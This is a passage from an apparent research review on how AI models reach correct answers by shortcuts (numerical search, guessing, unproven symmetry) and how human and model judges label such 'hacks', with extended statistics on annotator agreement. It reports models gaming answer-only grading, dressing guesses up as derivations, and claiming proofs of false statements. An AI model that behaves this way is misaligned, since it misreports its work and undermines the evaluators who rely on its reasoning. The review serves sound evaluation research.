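A program that looks for incorrect steps can't replace these judgments, because a solution can contain only correct steps and still not be the derivation the problem asks for. Suppose a problem asks for a derivation of the positive solution of x² + 3x − 41 = 0. The left-hand side is −1 at x = 5 and 13 at x = 6, so there is a solution in between. At the midpoint, 5.5, the left-hand side is 5.75, so the solution is between 5 and 5.5. A solver can keep halving the interval to get as close as they like to the true value, which is about 5.08.

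Every line of this search is correct, so a step checker has nothing to flag, even though the solver never uses the quadratic formula or any other algebraic method. Grading the final answer doesn't reveal the shortcut either. Ren and colleagues accepted numerical answers within 5% of the reference, so if the reference were 5.08, the second midpoint, 5.25, would already count as correct.

A step checker can also flag a clean solution for a mistake unrelated to any shortcut. In the test described earlier, this happened to about half of the clean solutions. The rates from that test imply that 93 of the 155 flagged solutions (60%) were hacks. Ren and colleagues put this share at about 42%, which would fit a collection where only 31% of the solutions were hacks. With either figure, a flag is weak evidence of a shortcut.

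### When the judge and the annotator use different rules

Zhuang and colleagues had one person label 100 arithmetic solutions, to test the model judge that measured shortcut use in their benchmark. They divided the solutions into 20 groups of five by model, instruction, and whether the problem was meant to have a shortcut, then compared the share of shortcuts that the person and the judge found in each group. The two sets of shares had a correlation of 0.85, but differed by 18.7 percentage points on average.

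These results are compatible because a constant difference doesn't affect correlation. If the person's share were 20 points higher than the judge's in every group, the correlation would be 1. The correlation may also mostly reflect the instructions. The person counted 40% of solutions as shortcuts under the ordinary step-by-step instruction and 88% under the one that encouraged number sense. A judge that detected only this large difference could get a high correlation without telling shortcuts from calculations within either set. Two annotators can also find the same share of shortcuts in a group but label different solutions as shortcuts.

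With only five solutions in each group, one different label changes the share by 20 points, so some of the average gap is probably chance. But the person found more shortcuts overall. The judge's rates, averaged over the same models and problem types in the full benchmark, were about 26% and 79%, compared with the person's 40% and 88%.

Zhuang and colleagues describe two kinds of disputed cases. In the first, a model rounds numbers to values other than powers of ten, such as 4,770 to 4,800 and 3,207 to 3,200. The person counted this as a shortcut, but the judge sometimes didn't. The judge's instructions list estimation as a shortcut, but the paper's definition requires the simplified problem to take less work, and multiplying 4,800 by 3,200 still requires computing 48 × 32. The judge may therefore have followed the definition better than the person did.

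The second kind involves questions such as whether 25% of 51,340 is more than 17,242. A model that divides by 4 gets 12,835, so the answer is no. Zhuang and colleagues list these questions among the disagreements, but also say that the person and the judge both labeled them as computation. If the labels matched, these questions can't explain any of the gap. They do show that the categories overlap, though, since replacing "25% of" with "divide by 4" is a standard mental shortcut.

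The person and the judge also used different codebooks. In the person's codebook, shortcuts included breaking up a number to simplify a calculation, such as writing 98 as 100 − 2. The judge's codebook excluded answers that work out exact values. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that their published rates are lower bounds, but this follows only if the person's broader standard is right.

### When the laborious route is the less admired one

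In their study of brainteasers, Han and colleagues consider the shortcut the better solution. They define brute force as a simple, exhaustive search through the possibilities, and a creative solution as one that uses an insight to reframe the problem or reduce the work. They prefer creative solutions because exhaustive search becomes impractical on larger problems.

A brute-force solution can still be a proof. In one puzzle, three students each take three of four subjects, and exactly two of each student's four statements are true. Each student skips one subject, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 arrangements. A solver who tests all 64 and finds that only one fits has proved the answer. Han and colleagues' definition covers this method, but their list of typical signs also includes guess-and-check, which may stop at the first answer that fits without ruling out the others. The label can therefore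 apply whether or not a solution proves its answer.

o3 labeled the solutions, including its own. The prompt presented the task as grading a student's exam, defined brute force, and included examples of solutions with and without it. o3 had to reply with only a 1 for brute force or guess-and-check, or a 0 for anything else. These labels are easy to count, but o3 could not mark a solution as mixed or doubtful, or give a reason that a person could check.

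Han and colleagues do not appear to have compared o3's brute-force labels with human ones, though they did check its work on other tasks. It correctly judged whether the answer was right in all 20 examples they sampled for each model, and they inspected 30 of the solutions it had divided into steps. Success at comparing answers is weak evidence that o3 can recognize a method, as the disagreement over creative steps suggests.

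### Annotators take shortcuts too

A shortcut that reads like a derivation is a kind of conflict item for annotators, because judging it by style gives a different label than checking the work. Checking takes more effort, so annotators have a reason to rely on style.

In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) looked for such habits in a different task. They paid 73 online workers to write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about short passages, and recorded signs of low effort, such as spending little time, copying words from the passage, always putting the correct answer first, and taking answers from the first or last sentence. These signs correlated moderately with workers' results on versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Malaviya and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that any particular worker used a heuristic.

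Workers who showed more signs of these habits generally wrote questions that were easier for models that had learned to use unreliable cues. A model trained on questions from the third of workers with the highest combined score for these signs answered 83.4% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 86.9% when the researchers chose the training workers at random. They found no clear link between the signs and how many questions a worker had already written, so fatigue doesn't seem to be the main cause.

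Some labeling procedures save human effort in ways that can leave wrong labels uncorrected. For *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, GPT-5.6 Sol labeled most of the chains of thought first, and a person then checked each label and corrected it where necessary. Accepting a plausible label takes less work than choosing one, so the person may have missed errors that a fresh reading would have caught. For its overall validity labels, *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* accepted the automatic label whenever its confidence was above 0.8 and sent only the other cases to human annotators. This saves a lot of reading, but if the automatic judge confidently mistook polished prose for a derivation, no annotator would correct the label.

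## How far do annotators agree?

Annotators agree almost perfectly on some labels for written reasoning and barely more than by chance on others. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Published values range from 0.98, between two students identifying strategies in logic problems, to 0.16, between a model judge and chemistry experts looking for shortcuts. None of the studies below measured how often two people agree that a solution takes a shortcut, so the evidence comes from related labels and from comparisons between people and model judges.

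### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of solutions that two annotators label the same way. It can be high even if both are guessing. If each marks a random 6% of solutions as shortcuts, they will agree on about 89% of all solutions, nearly always because both answered "clean". In 1960, the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa as a correction:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

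Here "observed" is the raw agreement, and "expected" is how often the annotators would agree if they assigned labels at random but each kept their own overall rate for each label.

Suppose two annotators label 100 solutions and agree on 90 of them. The table shows how much kappa depends on the base rate, the share of solutions they mark as shortcuts.

| | Each marks 50 shortcuts | Each marks 6 shortcuts |
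|---|---|---|
| Both say shortcut | 45 | 1 |
| Only one says shortcut | 10 | 10 |
| Both say clean | 45 | 89 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Suppose two annotators agree on 90 of 100 items. If each marks 50 items as shortcuts, expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. If each marks only 6, expected agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887, which leaves little room for improvement over chance, and kappa is 0.013/0.113, or about 0.11.

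Some researchers therefore prefer AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet published in 2008. It has the same form as kappa but a lower expected agreement, on the assumption that annotators guess only in some cases. With two labels, the expected agreement is

2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of solutions that the two annotators mark as shortcuts. For π = 0.06 this is 0.113, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.113)/(1 − 0.113), or about 0.89.

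Neither kappa nor AC1 is enough alone. In the right-hand column, the two annotators marked 11 solutions as shortcuts between them, but agreed on only one of those. That is a problem for anyone collecting examples of shortcuts, and the AC1 of 0.89 does not reveal it. The disagreement matters much less for collecting clean solutions, even though kappa is only 0.11.

AC1 can even be high for an annotator who does no work. If one annotator marks 6 of 100 solutions as shortcuts and another calls all 100 clean, they agree on 94. Kappa is then 0, but AC1 is 0.94. Publishing the counts in the first three rows is safest, since readers can calculate the rest from them.

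### From near-perfect to near-chance

Mondorf and Plank (2024) found the highest agreement, in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*. They gave five open models 12 logic problems about colored marbles, repeating each problem five times, and two students independently labeled the 300 responses by strategy. Most of the categories came from Van der Henst and colleagues' 2002 study of people.

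In one problem, there is a blue marble if and only if there is a white one, either a white or a red one but not both, and a red one if and only if there is a pink one. A solver can suppose that there is a blue marble and infer that there is a white one, no red one and no pink one. Another solver can build a chain of conditionals, in which blue implies white, white rules out red, and no red means no pink. Both solvers deduce the same thing, but an annotator can usually tell from the wording which strategy a solver used. The students' overall kappa was 0.98.

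In *Learning How to Cube* (Erata, Kouteili and colleagues, 2026), two experts agreed much less on a task that sounds similar. The researchers had trained a small model to help solve hard logical formulas by choosing a variable to split on, which gives one simpler formula where the variable is true and another where it is false. The model usually explained its choice in one to three sentences. The experts read 50 of these explanations and named the main heuristic in each from a list of twelve, such as picking the variable that appears most often or the one that splits the formula most evenly. Their kappa was 0.37, and the published counts imply that they named the same heuristic in about half of the explanations.

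Ren and colleagues compared their first model judge with the experts who had labeled 300 solutions as hacks or clean. Kappa was 0.62 in mathematics, 0.37 in physics and 0.16 in chemistry. The 95% confidence interval for chemistry runs from −0.04 to 0.36, so the judge's agreement with the experts there may be no better than chance.

Three other studies checked model judges against people. Song and colleagues compared six models' labels for 1,598 passages from 48 chains of thought with labels that four of the researchers had agreed on. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, used GPT-4o to detect where a model changes its approach partway through a solution. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, used a model to classify how other models grade solutions, for instance by solving the problem themselves or by following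 the given steps.

The last study in the table uses a different kind of label. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had two people and five model judges label 90 astronomy research questions by what later papers did with them, such as answering them or making partial progress.

| Study | Label | Who was compared | Raw agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
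| Mondorf and Plank | Strategy in a logic problem | Two students | – | κ = 0.98 |
| Erata and colleagues | Main heuristic, from twelve | Two experts | About 50% | κ = 0.37 |
| Erata and colleagues | Main heuristic, from twelve | Model judge and each expert | About 58% and 62% | κ = 0.45 and 0.48 |
| Ren and colleagues | Hack or clean, mathematics | Model judge and experts | 81% | κ = 0.62 |
| Ren and colleagues | Hack or clean, physics | Model judge and experts | 75% | κ = 0.37 |
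| Ren and colleagues | Hack or clean, chemistry | Model judge and experts | 64% | κ = 0.16 |
| Ren and colleagues | Type of shortcut, from six | Model judge and experts | 48% | κ = 0.21 |
| Ren and colleagues | Hack or clean | Two model judges | 92.5% | κ = 0.81 |
| Song and colleagues | Eleven families of moves | Six models and a human consensus | – | AC1 = 0.85 to 0.91 |
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | Change of approach | Model judge and human majority | – | κ = 0.79 |
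| Sun and colleagues | How a model graded a solution | Model and manual labels | 74% | – |
| Mao | Fate of a research question | Two people | – | κ = 0.17 |
| Mao | Fate of a research question | Leading models with each other | – | κ = 0.60 |

The raw agreement for Erata and colleagues is an estimate from their kappas and from how often each annotator used each label.

Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. The 74% agreement in Sun and colleagues' study would correspond to a kappa of 0.48 if the two labels were equally common, but only 0.19 if one label made up 80% of each annotator's choices. The same is true of Song and colleagues' AC1 values. If each family of moves applied to 10% of passages, a model that never assigned any family would have an AC1 of about 0.89.

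For that reason, it helps that Song and colleagues also reported F1, which ignores the cases where both annotators leave a label out:

F1 = 2 × shared labels / (labels from the model + labels from the people)

The six models scored between 65% and 77%. They also rank differently on the two measures, with GPT-5 second by F1 and fifth by AC1.

### Why do the figures differ so much?

The studies use different tasks, texts and annotators, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of the spread in agreement. The explanations below are hypotheses, and some fit the figures better than others.

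One possible explanation is that annotators agree about the visible form of a text but disagree about the process or purpose behind it. The marble strategies fit this explanation. So do the results of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, who counted a change of approach only if the text contained a phrase such as "wait" and then revised the plan. To decide whether a solution is a hack, annotators have to judge what the problem tests, which isn't in the text.

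But visible form can't fully explain agreement. Erata and colleagues' experts were also labeling what short texts said, and they often disagreed. Mondorf and Plank's students agreed perfectly on whether each response's reasoning was sound, which is not a matter of wording. Their problems had only three or four premises about marbles, so an annotator could check every step. Agreement may depend more on how easily an annotator can check a label than on whether the label describes the surface of the text.

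The number of categories may also affect agreement. Ren and colleagues' judge had an overall kappa of 0.42 with experts when classifying solutions as hack or clean. For the 67 solutions that both called hacks, kappa was only 0.21 when choosing among six types of shortcut. But much of the disagreement over type came from the judge answering "other" where the expert had named a specific type, which happened in 25 of the 35 solutions they classified differently.

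Limiting annotators to one category may reduce agreement more than giving them many to choose from. Mondorf and Plank's students could mark several strategies in one response. Erata and colleagues' experts had to name one main heuristic, although the model judge found an average of 2.2 heuristics per explanation. If an explanation gives equal weight to two heuristics and two experts each pick one at random, they will agree only half the time, even if both understood the explanation correctly.

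Expertise doesn't explain the spread in any simple way, since the students agreed more than the experts did. But experts usually get harder material, and none of these studies tested the difference fairly by giving both groups the same solutions.

Training is a more plausible explanation. Mondorf and Plank's students received detailed explanations and many examples, asked questions, and labeled practice responses. They began the real work only when both felt confident about every strategy. Ren and colleagues' experiments with their judge give a rough idea of how much better instructions can help. Revising its instructions and adding two more model judges raised raw agreement with experts from 71.6% to 75.4%. (They also report 73.3% for the first judge, which matches the kappas above.) However, training can raise kappa either by helping annotators see what is in a solution or by teaching them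 the same arbitrary rule for doubtful cases.

### Rare labels

Base rates affect these figures, and for some we can estimate by how much. In Ren and colleagues' sample, experts called 46% of the mathematics solutions hacks, but only 27% of the physics ones. Raw agreement with the judge was 6 percentage points lower in physics, while kappa was 0.25 lower. If hacks had been as common in physics as in mathematics, the 75% agreement in physics would have given a kappa of 0.50, so base rates account for about half of the gap in kappa. The same adjustment raises the chemistry kappa only from 0.16 to 0.27, so most of the disagreement in chemistry is real.

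Kappa also depends on how researchers choose their sample. Ren and colleagues deliberately included many solutions that the judge had flagged, but the judge flagged only about 13% of all the physics solutions from the same three models. If flagged and unflagged verdicts were each right as often across all those solutions as in the sample, the same judge's raw agreement would rise to about 79% and its kappa would fall to about 0.29.

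Kappa is almost useless for very rare labels. Erata and colleagues calculated it separately for each heuristic. For recognizing structural patterns, the judge's kappa with the first expert was −0.03, although they agreed on 90% of the explanations. The expert had used the label four times and the judge once, for a different explanation. For eliminating clauses, kappa was 0 with both experts because the judge never used the label. Erata and colleagues therefore treat these values as unstable.

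High kappas can also be misleading. Mondorf and Plank's lowest kappa, 0.79, was for a strategy that appeared in only about 3% of one model's 60 responses. A single disagreement could explain it, because kappa is 0.79 if one student marked three responses as using the strategy and the other marked only two of those three. Mondorf and Plank also report a kappa of 1.0 for the soundness of Llama 2 7B's reasoning, but none of its reasoning was sound. If both students marked every response as unsound, the formula gives 0/0, and the 1.0 is a convention.

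Each disagreement lowers kappa more when a label is rare, but kappa can still be high if the label is clear enough to keep disagreements few. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found changes of approach in only about 6% of solutions, the same rate as in the right-hand column of the worked example, but their judge had a kappa of 0.79 with the human majority. If such changes were equally rare in the sample they checked, the judge and the majority must have agreed on about 98% of solutions.

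### Annotators can make the same mistake

Even perfect agreement does not show that a label is right. Two annotators who both mistake polished prose for a derivation will agree on the wrong label. This is a particular problem for model judges, which may make the same mistakes because their training data and methods are similar.

In Mao's study, the leading models had a kappa of 0.60 with one another. The two people had a kappa of only 0.17, and each model's kappa with the professional annotator, one of those two people, was between 0.17 and 0.26. A researcher who had checked the judges only against each other would have thought the labels were fairly reliable. Mao concludes that the categories failed, not the judges, and recommends measuring how far people agree before scoring any judge against them. (The labels weren't worthless. Comparisons between different ways of generating questions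 came out the same way under three judges.)

Ren and colleagues found a milder form of the same pattern. Two of their judges, from Google and Anthropic, had a kappa of 0.81 with each other but only about 0.53 each with the experts, measured on a different sample. A majority vote of three judges agreed with the experts only slightly better than the best single judge did (kappa of 0.547 versus 0.529).

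If the judges' mistakes were independent, voting should have helped more. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time. The gain was small partly because the third judge, GPT-5.2, was weaker than the others. But Ren and colleagues also conclude that the remaining errors are not random noise that voting would remove.

Sun and colleagues found that many models overlook flawed reasoning when the final answer is correct. They took correct solutions to math problems and damaged the reasoning but kept the answer, for instance by deleting an essential step, shuffling the steps or making the argument circular. Nine reasoning models then graded the results. The best, Claude Fable 5, marked down 83% of the flawed solutions, and GPT-5 only 52%. Yet the models solved at least 95% of the original problems themselves, and caught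 at least 97% of flawed solutions that also had a wrong answer.

In one example, Jeff has twice as many toy cars as trucks and 60 vehicles in all. The solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that there must be 20 trucks, without ever adding the trucks and cars to get 3t = 60. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain.

Sun and colleagues tested whether four open models had accepted flawed solutions because the final answers were correct. They changed only the final answer in each solution, to a wrong one, and the models reversed between half and 87% of their verdicts. A model that looks for shortcuts in correct solutions could easily make the same mistake, and a second model's agreement would provide little reassurance.

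In the same study, 195 people also graded solutions to an easier set of problems. They correctly marked down 75% of the flawed solutions, only 6 percentage points below their success rate at solving problems. But when the flaw was a missing step, they did little better than chance. Many shortcut labels are meant to catch skipped work, so two annotators could agree that a solution is clean because neither noticed the gap.

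### When nobody has measured human agreement

Ren and colleagues had one expert label each solution, and Song and colleagues' annotators settled their labels through discussion. Using one label per solution lets researchers cover more solutions, and discussion can correct oversights, but neither method shows how far annotators working independently would have agreed. Without that information, it is hard to say whether a model judge did well.

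A simple model shows why. Suppose shortcut and clean solutions are equally common, one annotator labels a share a of them correctly, another labels a share b correctly, and their mistakes are independent and equally likely for both labels. Their agreement is then ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and kappa simplifies to

κ = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Two experts who are each right 80% of the time have a kappa of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other. A perfect judge has a kappa of only 1 × 0.6 = 0.60 with each expert, because it disagrees whenever that expert is wrong.

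Ren and colleagues' mathematics sample comes close to the equal split that this model assumes. Their kappa of 0.62 could mean that either the experts or the judge was always right and the other was right 81% of the time. The judge is unlikely to have always been right, since one expert caught a false claim that it had accepted, but the truth could be anywhere between these two extremes.

The same model gives reason for caution about a common argument for using model judges. Erata and colleagues report that their judge agreed with each expert at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. With only 50 explanations, the difference could be chance. If it is real, it could arise from a judge that was right 90% of the time and experts who were right 80% of the time, which would give kappas of 0.48 between the judge and each expert and 0.36 between experts.

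But a judge that shared a bias with both experts could produce the same figures. This judge labelled 24 explanations with the most common heuristic, counting how often a variable appears, while the experts labelled 16 and 21. Its instructions also included five examples on which two human annotators had agreed, which may have helped it match them. And when people agree with each other as little as Mao's annotators did, matching their level of agreement is a low standard.

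### Is disagreement noise?

Researchers usually treat disagreement as noise and remove it by taking a majority vote or discussing each case until everyone agrees. In 2022, Barbara Plank, who co-wrote the marble study, argued that this often throws away information. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, but some arises because more than one label is reasonable, which Plank called human label variation. She urged researchers to keep and publish each annotator's labels.

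Disagreements over shortcut labels probably come from both mistakes and differences in judgment. An annotator who overlooks a missing case has made a mistake, and will usually admit it when a colleague points it out. But two annotators can also agree on every fact about a solution and still disagree on whether it skips too much. This may be true of the solutions that Ren and colleagues' experts marked as borderline.

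Researchers can partly separate noise from ambiguity by having annotators label some solutions again after a few weeks, without seeing their earlier labels. If an annotator disagrees with their own earlier labels about as often as with a colleague's, most of the disagreement is noise. If they repeat their own labels but still disagree with the colleague, the two are applying different standards. The second reviews by Ren and colleagues' experts and by Mondorf and Plank's students don't test this, because they were meant to correct labels rather than produce independent ones.

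A test by Erata and colleagues suggests that some categories are themselves blurred. They grouped 2,000 explanations by vocabulary to see whether distinct strategies would emerge. The groups overlapped heavily, scoring 0.09 on a scale where values above 0.5 usually indicate clear separation. This is weak evidence because two explanations can use the same words for different strategies, but Erata and colleagues also advise treating their counts as rough descriptions.

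When solutions are ambiguous, there is good reason to keep the whole distribution of labels. Imagine 100 solutions, of which every expert calls 20 shortcuts and 40 clean. For each of the other 40, 40% of experts call it a shortcut and 60% call it clean. A majority vote of a large panel gives 20 shortcuts, while the average expert finds 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 36. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first can't tell that the experts disagreed about 40 solutions. A judge that called those 40 clean and agreed with the experts on the other 60 would get a perfect score against the majority, while a typical expert would not.

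The main objection to collecting several labels per solution is cost. At five labels per solution, the 300 expert labels that Ren and colleagues collected would have covered only 60 solutions. Even five labels give only a rough estimate of the share of experts who would call a solution a shortcut, with a standard error of up to 22 percentage points. A reasonable compromise is to collect several labels for a random subset of solutions and one for each of the rest.

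Reporting the distribution of answers also doesn't fix a badly posed question. If some experts call a solution a shortcut because its argument has a gap, and others call it clean because it uses the right method, the percentages mix answers to two different questions. Asking about the gap and the method separately would be better. Similarly, Erata and colleagues' experts might have agreed more often if they could have named every heuristic they saw. Where experts disagree about a fact, such as whether 987,643 is prime, they should do the division instead of counting votes.

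## How often do correct answers rest on shortcuts?

Nobody has a reliable overall rate. Published figures for difficult problems range from 8% to 100% of a model's correct answers. The highest figures date from early 2025 and include every correct answer backed by a flawed argument. The lower figures include only shortcuts, but they come from model judges that often make mistakes.

### Correct answers, flawed arguments

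In early 2025, models often gave the right final answer to an olympiad problem but could rarely prove it. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 455 problems from International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlists. Seven evaluators with olympiad medals or graduate training read the solutions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, fully solved 3.8% of the problems. The table covers only problems with a definite final answer.

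| Model | Correct final answers | Share of those with a fully correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

The percentages in the last column may be based on very few solutions. They are consistent with 2 of 14 for o3-mini and 1 of 8 for o1.

In one example from Mahdavi and colleagues, the problem is to find all functions f such that f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). The model tries simple forms, finds that f(x) = kx works, and gives that as its answer. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't shown that no other function works. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that the models relied on heuristics, shortcuts and educated guesses. That fits this example, but the models' most common type of error was inventing false facts, which isn't necessarily a shortcut.

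*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to counting shortcuts. Its dataset, MathOlympiadEval, includes solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 contest problems with definite answers. The models got 117 answers right, and mathematics graduate students found the reasoning sound in 58 of those (49.6%). On the IMO problems, the models got 13 of 31 answers right, none with sound reasoning.

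The students used the label "Solution by Guess" for arguments that relied on particular examples, unproven patterns or other leaps. Guessing was the main error in 34.1% of the flawed solutions. If it was equally common among flawed solutions with correct answers, it accounts for about 17% of all correct answers. Most of the other flawed solutions contained logical fallacies, so the share of unsound solutions is a poor measure of shortcut use.

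A model can also guess that a problem's solution is symmetric. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimization problem in which o3-mini assumed that two sides of a figure were equal without proving that this gave the optimum. If two nonnegative numbers add up to 10, assuming that they are equal gives the correct maximum for their product, 25, but the wrong maximum for the sum of their squares, 50 instead of 100. The same kind of assumption led a model to answer 3,081 instead of 2,625 on one of the harder problems in the paper's benchmark, OlymMATH. Sun, Min and colleagues selected problems on which such guesses often fail, but did not measure how often models guess.

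Guesses earn little credit in a contest that grades proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The best model averaged 12.6 of 42 points over four attempts, and seven models averaged 2.0 or less. The models often found a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held. Petrov and colleagues think training that rewards a clearly marked final answer also distorted some solutions. On one problem, QwQ correctly deduced that every even number works, then gave only the number 2 as its final answer.

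### Much better proofs

These scores are now out of date. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six IMO problems with proofs in ordinary language. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. A system built on a DeepSeek model scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam exam, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

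*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) applied a stricter rule to the 2026 IMO. A solution earned 7 points if the argument was complete and 0 if it left any essential step unproved. Claude Fable 5 completed the contest under this rule, while weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs. Some models from outside the leading companies now have the necessary skill too. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) reached the gold-medal threshold with open models that worked entirely in ordinary language.

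Models can still present an invalid argument as a proof. For a test called BrokenArXiv, the MathArena team altered statements from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them, so any proof a model claimed had to contain an error. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 72% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. The test doesn't show how often these models give invalid proofs of true statements, because it only asked for proofs that were impossible.

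Human graders don't always have a precise standard for a valid proof. Scientific American describes a 2026 test in which experts accepted AI-written proofs of research-level results if the flaws were minor and easy to fix, and some answers were borderline.

High proof scores show that a model can write a full derivation when the task requires one, but not what it does when only the final answer counts. GPT-5.5, which had high proof scores, often appeared to take shortcuts on a different test.

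### How many answers did the judge flag?

Ren and colleagues looked for correct answers that bypass the skill a problem is meant to test. Their panel of model judges flagged the following shares of solutions.

| Problems | All model versions | Strongest current versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook problems | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Contest problems | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions | 37.4% | 26.3% |

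These rates include solutions with wrong answers, although Ren and colleagues' definition of a hack requires a correct answer. The last column of the next table addresses this section's question more directly. It covers the contest and Humanity's Last Exam problems for eight of the eleven models.

| Model | Correct answers | Flagged, all solutions | Flagged, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% |
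| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 35.7% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% |

Ren and colleagues write that the share of correct answers flagged by the judges grows steeply as models weaken. This trend depends mostly on the two weakest models. GPT-5.2 solved fewer than half as many problems as GPT-5.5, but the judges flagged a slightly smaller share of its correct answers. The 44.1% figure for GPT-4.1 is also based on few solutions, since it would fit 15 flagged answers out of 34 correct ones.

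Difficulty alone doesn't explain how often the judges flagged solutions. They flagged 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, and 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that models may take fewer shortcuts when the answer is hard to guess and check, such as a long formula, than when it is a whole number, which is often easier to find by search. They don't claim to have shown that this causes the difference.

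Shortcuts also led to right answers more often for some models than others. About 43% of Claude Opus 4.7's flagged solutions and 42% of its unflagged ones had the right answer, so a grader who sees only final answers would credit both about equally often. For GPT-4.1, only 7% of flagged solutions were right.

### Do newer versions take fewer shortcuts?

Ren and colleagues compared successive versions of three model families on 289 problems and found that newer versions were mostly flagged for shortcuts less often. The flagged share fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. One judge from outside each family scored its answers. Because the judges differed between families, the percentages aren't comparable across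 them.

The exception comes mainly from wrong answers. In the larger set of problems, the flagged share of correct answers rose only from 21.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The totals imply that the flagged share of wrong answers rose from about 21% to 46%. Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have guessed much more often when it couldn't solve a problem, but those guesses added little to its score.

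### Forbidding shortcuts

If a model could have derived the answers it reached by shortcuts, forbidding shortcuts should produce more sound solutions. Ren and colleagues tested this on 1,008 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to contest and Humanity's Last Exam problems. They wrote four prompts:

- "Ban-list" forbids particular shortcuts, such as numerical search and guess-and-check.
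- "Necessity" gives no credit unless the reasoning proves that the answer must be correct.
- "Guardrail" also requires a derivation, but allows exhaustive search where that is the intended method.
- "Pre-commit" makes the model name its method before solving, then mark each key step as derived or guessed.

Every prompt told the model to say that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously if it had no valid derivation.

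| Share of solutions | Standard | Ban-list | Necessity | Guardrail | Pre-commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41.5% | 38.3% | 37.6% | 39.8% | 33.3% |
| Correct and unflagged | 34.7% | 34.8% | 34.1% | 35.1% | 31.3% |
| Flagged | 22.3% | 10.5% | 9.6% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| Declined to answer | 0% | 13.2% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 22.5% |

Under the strictest prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts and that the models had little untapped ability to derive those answers instead.

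The ban-list prompt supports this better than the pre-commit prompt, which was the strictest. The ban-list prompt lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points without reducing correct, unflagged answers. The pre-commit prompt lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, of which 3.4 came from answers the judges would have accepted. Much of that 3.4-point loss came from Claude Opus 4.7, whose correct, unflagged answers dropped from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini's barely changed. A model that declines to answer may have lacked a derivation, or it may have had one but had low confidence in it.

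On easier problems, the prompts sometimes increased the number of sound solutions. The share of answers to contest mathematics problems that were correct and unflagged rose from 51.9% to 56.2% under the necessity prompt, so the models could probably have derived some of the answers they had earlier reached by shortcuts.

The prompts describe what the judges look for, because Ren and colleagues based both the prompts and the judges on the same expert labels. The fall in flagged solutions may therefore also be partly due to models writing up their guesses to look more like derivations. The option to decline was meant to discourage this, but only a fresh set of expert labels could show whether it did.

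### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

All these rates depend on a panel that misses some shortcuts and flags some clean solutions. On the expert-labeled sample, it caught 63 of 103 shortcuts (a detection rate of d = 61.2%) and flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (a false-alarm rate of f = 16.8%).

Suppose the true share of shortcuts in some set of solutions is p. The panel flags a share d of the shortcuts and a share f of the rest, so the flagged rate is

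q = dp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

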